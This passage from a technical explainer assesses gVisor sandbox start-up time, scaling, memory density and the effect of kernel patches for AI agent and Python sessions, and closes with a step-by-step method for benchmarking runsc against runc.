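Node.js has to load much more than the Go program before it can answer. Python with pandas is probably closer to Node.js, so a provider should expect delays if many users open sessions on one machine in the same second.

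A provider can avoid much of this wait by restoring sandboxes from snapshots. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and found that restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of memory. A 100 MB snapshot with the packages already loaded would take 0.63 seconds to restore, compared with 2.4 seconds for starting and importing in the worked session. That would save more time than gVisor adds to the whole session with the smaller file.

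Another option is to keep a pool of sandboxes running before anyone needs them. Google Cloud says its Agent Sandbox service can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster this way, 90 percent of them within 200 milliseconds. Because these sandboxes are already running, the figures are little evidence of how fast gVisor starts.

### 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds

*gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, August 2026) announced that Google's Kubernetes service could scale up to 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. The test used Ray, a system that spreads Python work across many machines. Moritz and colleagues round the time to 20 seconds and label their chart "Sandbox Creation Time". The time therefore covers creating the sandboxes, not importing pandas or running a user's script in each one.

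The sandboxes were spread over thousands of machines. If there were 2,000 machines, each would have started 50 sandboxes, at about three per second, which is not unusual for gVisor. Ray handles the harder part, which is deciding where to put 100,000 sandboxes and keeping track of them.

The setup also avoids creating a new Kubernetes pod for each sandbox. Ray's documentation recommends including runsc in the image that Ray's workers use, so a sandbox can start inside a worker that is already running. A provider that creates a pod for each session, or has to rent the machines first, probably won't get the same speed.

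Modal has reported similar scale. According to InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026), its rebuilt platform supports millions of sandboxes at once and can create tens of thousands per second. These figures also describe a whole platform, so they don't isolate gVisor's contribution.

### Memory and density

Each sandbox needs memory for its own Sentry. Moebius and colleagues measured 24.7 MiB for each idle copy of their Go program under gVisor and 3.9 MiB under runc. A Linux microVM needed about twice as much as gVisor. Part of gVisor's extra memory came from the program file. Ordinary containers on one host can share that file in memory, but the gVisor containers in this test did not.

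At that rate, gVisor adds about 20 GiB for a thousand idle sessions, compared with 127 GiB for microVMs, calculated from Google Cloud's figures. The extra memory matters less once a session has loaded pandas and some data. gVisor's performance guide describes the Sentry's memory use as mostly fixed, with a smaller part that grows with the number of open files and connections.

gVisor can also give memory back. Wu and colleagues cite research in which an agent's memory use jumped to as much as 15.4 times its average within a second or two. They explain that the Sentry can tell the host directly when a program has freed memory, whereas a virtual machine typically needs a special driver for this. A provider can then use that memory for other sessions.

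Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, tested how many sandboxes running the Chrome browser fit on one cloud machine with eight virtual processors and 30 GB of memory. With swap, which moves idle memory to a disk, the machine could reliably hold 200 sandboxes under runc, 160 under gVisor, and 50 or 20 in virtual machines, depending on the software that ran them. Without swap, the limits were 120 under runc and about 80 under gVisor, calculated from the project's percentages.

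With 200 sandboxes on a machine under runc, the slowest 1 percent of the browsers took more than four minutes to become ready.

In *Do more with less*, Williams and Linde (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a Google machine with 48 virtual processors. The machine held 61 agents in microVMs and 88 in gVisor before health checks began to fail regularly. Saving idle agents to disk and restoring them on demand gave a much larger gain than changing the sandbox, raising the number to 274 with start-up times under five seconds. Williams and Linde give no figure for runc. They work for Google, which sells this service.

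### Private kernel patches

Large companies may get faster results with gVisor than other users do because their version of Linux is faster. Perot and Chen state that Google, Ant and Modal have kernel patches that significantly improve gVisor's performance. Other users often find that programs with a lot of input and output run more slowly, and some have formed a poor first impression of gVisor as a result. Perot and Chen give no figures for the difference.

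The patches may have contributed to Modal's results and to Google's results for start-up and density. GKE Sandbox's custom platform may have helped Google too. Moebius et al. and Sivaraman et al. used ordinary Ubuntu machines, so their results are probably a better guide for outsiders.

Vagin's proposed change to KVM made each host call about 1.1 microseconds faster. That would save only an estimated 0.02 seconds in the worked session, even if every call needed the host. A program that makes 100,000 host calls per second would save about 0.11 seconds of every second. By the same model, a patch that made page faults faster would help a session with large tables much more.

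### How to run a fair test

A provider can answer most of these questions by timing its own sessions with and without gVisor. The comparison should change only the runtime, so that any consistent difference comes from gVisor.

1. **Use the same conditions.** Run the same script and image under runsc and runc on the same machine, with the same limits on processor time and memory. Set the number of threads explicitly, because gVisor may show Python more processors than it can use. Keep Docker's normal filter and the host's defences against processor flaws switched on for runc.
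2. **Time each step.** Measure start-up, imports, loading, computation, drawing and saving separately. Use at least two sizes of data, one ten times as large as the other, to see which delays grow.
3. **Test cold and warm caches.** For a cold run, clear the host's page cache from outside the sandbox. For a warm run, run the script once first and ignore the result. Check whether the data really came from disk, since caching probably distorted Junior's comparison.
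4. **Add realistic load.** Test one session alone and then as many at once as the provider expects on a machine. Include sudden bursts of new sessions.
5. **Check the output.** A script that stops early looks fast. Many of the cases that Tan and colleagues ran failed even under runc, so compare times only for runs that succeed under both.
6. **Record the setup.** Note the gVisor release, the platform, the file-system settings and the host kernel, including any private patches.
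7. **Repeat the runs.** Alternate between runsc and runc, so that a change in the machine's temperature or load affects both. Report the median and the slowest few percent.

The number of runs needed depends on how much session times vary. In Agent Sandbox's tests without swap, the same kind of machine sometimes held 170 sandboxes and sometimes failed at 130. If the standard deviation of a session's time is 10 percent of its average, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 17 percent slowdown takes about six runs with each runtime, and the same chance of detecting a 5 percent slowdown takes about 63.
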